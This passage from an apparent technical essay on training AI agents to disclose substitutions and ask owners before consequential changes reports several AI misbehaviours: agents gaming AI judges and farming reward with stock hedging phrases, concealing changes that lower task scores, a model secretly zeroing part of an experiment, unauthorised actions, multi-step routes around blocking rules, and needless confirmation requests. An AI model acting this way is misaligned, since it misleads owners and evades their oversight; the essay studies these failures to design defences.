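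They add that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about but omit anything the developers didn't think to ask about. This matters for permitted substitutions because, if the owner's standing permission covers Birch, using it breaks no instruction, and a confession about compliance might not mention it. The request should therefore include a line such as "name every service you used that the owner didn't name". The harness would also have to show the answer to the owner. In variant C, the answer would come after the customer list had gone to Cedar.

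An agent could instead report problems while it works. Lee and colleagues trained agents to report their own scheming through a tool call, which reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did, according to *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026). Golchin and Wetter gave similar tools to four models without training them to report. When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the misbehaviour that a judge found.

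### Learning to ask

When the owner has to decide, the agent should ask a question, not just give notice. *STaR-GATE* (2024) is an early example of training language models to ask clarifying questions. According to Chen and colleagues, it attributed models' failure to ask such questions to the human preference data used in their training. This is plausible, because a person comparing two replies may prefer the one that answers over the one that only asks.

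*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) addresses the same problem by looking beyond the next reply. A question about Birch looks unhelpful by itself but deserves credit if the owner's answer leads to a better result. *Socratic Students* (2025) uses question-asking for a different purpose, teaching models to learn. Chen and colleagues also cite two 2025 projects in which agents with tools asked clarifying questions. In one of them, the agent chose its questions by the value of the information they would bring.

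Safety Sentry trained a separate guard model instead of training the agent itself. To get data, the researchers ran agents on nine real business applications and had two language models label each proposed action. The researchers then settled disagreements and checked every label in the test set. Many tasks included a short profile of the user. Such profiles would also suit substitution data, because whether to ask about Birch depends on the owner as well as the service.

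### Designing the reward

Suppose that 10% of an agent's substitutions are consequential. Reporting one earns +1, silence about one earns −1, a needless notice costs $k$, and silence about a trivial change earns nothing. An agent that always reports earns, on average for each substitution,

$$0.1-0.9k.$$

A selective agent that reports 90% of the consequential changes and 5% of the rest earns

$$0.1\,(0.9-0.1)-0.9\times0.05\,k=0.08-0.045k.$$

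Most owners would prefer the selective agent, but always reporting gets a higher reward unless $k$, the penalty for a needless notice, is above $0.02/0.855\approx0.023$. A developer who sets no penalty, thinking that more openness can't hurt, will train the agent to report every formatting library.

Setting $k$ slightly above 0.023 isn't enough, because training can produce other policies that earn more than the selective agent. An agent that reports 98% of consequential changes and 40% of trivial ones earns $0.096-0.36k$. With $k=0.03$ that is 0.085, compared with 0.079 for the selective agent. The selective agent earns more than this one only when $k$ is above about 0.05.

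It is easier to choose $k$ by deciding how likely a change should be to matter before the agent mentions it. If that probability is $p$, reporting earns $p-(1-p)k$ and silence earns $-p$, so reporting pays when

$$p>\frac{k}{2+k}.$$

This is Horvitz's threshold for acting, with a benefit of 2 and a harm of $k$. If $k$ is 0.1, the agent should report anything with more than about a 5% chance of being consequential; if $k$ is 0.5, the threshold is 20%. Needless notices also make owners less likely to read the useful ones, so a $k$ between 0.2 and 0.5 seems a reasonable place to start.

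Another flaw in the original numbers is that they reward the agent for making consequential changes. If Alder will be back in ten minutes, an agent that waits gets 0, while one that switches to Birch and reports it gets +1. Subtracting 1 from both outcomes fixes this. A reported change then scores 0 and a concealed one scores −2. The gap is still 2, so the thresholds stay the same, but the agent no longer gains by making a change just to report it.

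Unauthorised changes need a separate penalty, applied whenever one appears in the log. If the penalty applied only when the agent admitted a change, the agent would receive more reward by hiding it.

### How training goes wrong

Rewarding disclosure can easily produce an agent that asks and reports too much. According to its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tests for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" because earlier research had found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking. When Golchin and Wetter told models that their evaluation depended on using the reporting tools, the number of reports rose to about 147% of the number warranted, but the models still never reported high-severity misbehaviour. After each round of training, the developer should measure how often the agent gives needless notices or asks needless questions in trivial cases. The developer should also break down the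 disclosure rate by severity, since a rise in the total could come entirely from minor changes, such as $12 charges.

An agent can also learn to use a stock phrase such as "I may have used alternative tools where necessary". Suppose the selective agent adds it to every report, and the judge doesn't count it as a needless notice but gives it credit for disclosing a consequential change 5% of the time. The agent then gains an extra $0.01\times2\times0.05=0.001$ in reward per substitution with no penalty, so training will favour the phrase. One check is to shuffle the reports and grade each against the log of a different job, since a report that still gets credit isn't specific enough.

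More generally, the agent may learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. In early experiments for *MEMENTO* (2026), which trained agents to take notes on long documents, models often exploited the AI judge. The researchers then screened each answer for hedging, ambiguity and excessive length, and gave no reward if they detected an exploit. They also used a different, much larger judge for the final evaluation. A disclosure project should do both, and have people grade a sample of the reports. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the scores from the other judge and from people stay flat, the developer should stop training and read the reports.

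Training a lie detector specifically for the task may not help much. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that trained detectors barely beat ordinary prompted models on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and that larger prompted models often did better. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), training a model against a lie detector reduces deception under certain conditions, including that the detector catches a high share of lies. Otherwise, the model may learn to evade the detector.

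The agent may also hide a change because admitting it lowers the score for the task. A judge of "helpfulness" might score "All 400 invoices went out" higher than a report that also mentions an extra $12. If mentioning the $12 lowers the task score by more than 2 points, the agent gets a higher total score by staying silent, even with the disclosure reward. To check for this, the developer can give the task judge two reports on the same job that differ only in the sentence about Birch. If the scores differ, the judge should score the task from the invoices that customers received, without seeing the report.

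Finally, an agent may learn to disclose unauthorised changes instead of avoiding them. For example, it might upload the customer list to Cedar without asking and report it afterwards. Anthropic saw something similar in tests where models objected to the AI research they were helping with. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced part of an experiment with zeros and admitted it only when asked directly, while several other models made unauthorised changes and disclosed them. Disclosing the changes was better than hiding them, but none of these models had permission. Developers can check for this problem by including jobs in which the agent should wait or ask, and counting unauthorised changes before and after training. The training has failed if the disclosure rate and the number of unauthorised changes both rise.

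### Training, instructions and enforcement

Training isn't the only way to get a change reported, and it is usually the slowest to set up.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Can cover changes that nobody listed in advance | Hard to correct quickly, and uncertain in unfamiliar cases |
| Instructions | Take effect at once and can reflect one owner's wishes | The model may overlook them, and a deployer may contradict them |
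| Software that logs | Records a new vendor even if the model doesn't mention it | Doesn't tell the owner which of 300 entries matter |
| Software that blocks | Can stop the upload to Cedar before it happens | Also stops some harmless changes, and misses routes that its rules don't cover |

An instruction is the natural first step. Sethi and colleagues nearly eliminated dishonest reports of failed lookups just by adding one to the prompt. Nobody has compared an instruction with training on the same substitutions, so a developer should measure what a good instruction achieves before training the agent. If an instruction raises the disclosure rate from 72% to 95%, training can improve only the remaining 5% and could easily raise the rate of needless notices.

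For variant C, blocking should come before either. A trained agent that asks about new vendors 98% of the time will still upload a customer list without permission one time in fifty, and the firm can't get the list back. Software can hold every request that sends customer data to an unapproved company until the owner answers. Chen and colleagues describe such systems, including one that turns a user's policies into checks that software can run.

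Rules about single actions can miss a series of steps that each look harmless. An agent might export the customer list to a file, put the file in shared storage and then give Cedar access to the storage. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long jobs after incidents with it, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. A blocking system for vendors should similarly track where the data ends up.

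Training is most useful for the tasks the other methods don't cover, such as noticing that a new formatting library rounds tax differently or explaining a switch in words the owner will understand. Logs from those methods can provide the training data.

### Unfamiliar tools

An agent trained on email services and formatting libraries will eventually have to replace a payment processor or a courier. The most striking evidence that honesty can carry over to different tasks comes from Li and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model on questions about school subjects changed how it answered after long agent tasks. Chaurasia and colleagues found that this transfer can be fragile, since a small change in the source of the false answers removed much of the effect. Safety Sentry performed reasonably well on the email service excluded from its training data.

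Results from newer models are somewhat encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, after changes ranging from the initial training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. However, it found that better performance by the model for long jobs on tests written from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production.

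An agent trained to disclose a change of email service may not disclose a change of courier. A developer can test this by leaving a whole category, such as payments, out of the training data, then comparing the agent's disclosure rate in that category with its rates in the categories it was trained on. Leaving out only a few vendors tests very little, since vendors such as Birch and Cedar differ mainly in name.

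The hardest version of the test uses a type of consequence that was left out of training. The training jobs could cover prices, recipients and sender addresses but not how long a vendor keeps data, and the test could include a replacement that stores customer records for ten years instead of 90 days. An agent that has learned a list of facts to report will probably miss this, while one that has learned to consider what the owner would want to know has a better chance of catching it. The developer should run the same test on the model without this training but with a good instruction, because it may already do just as well.
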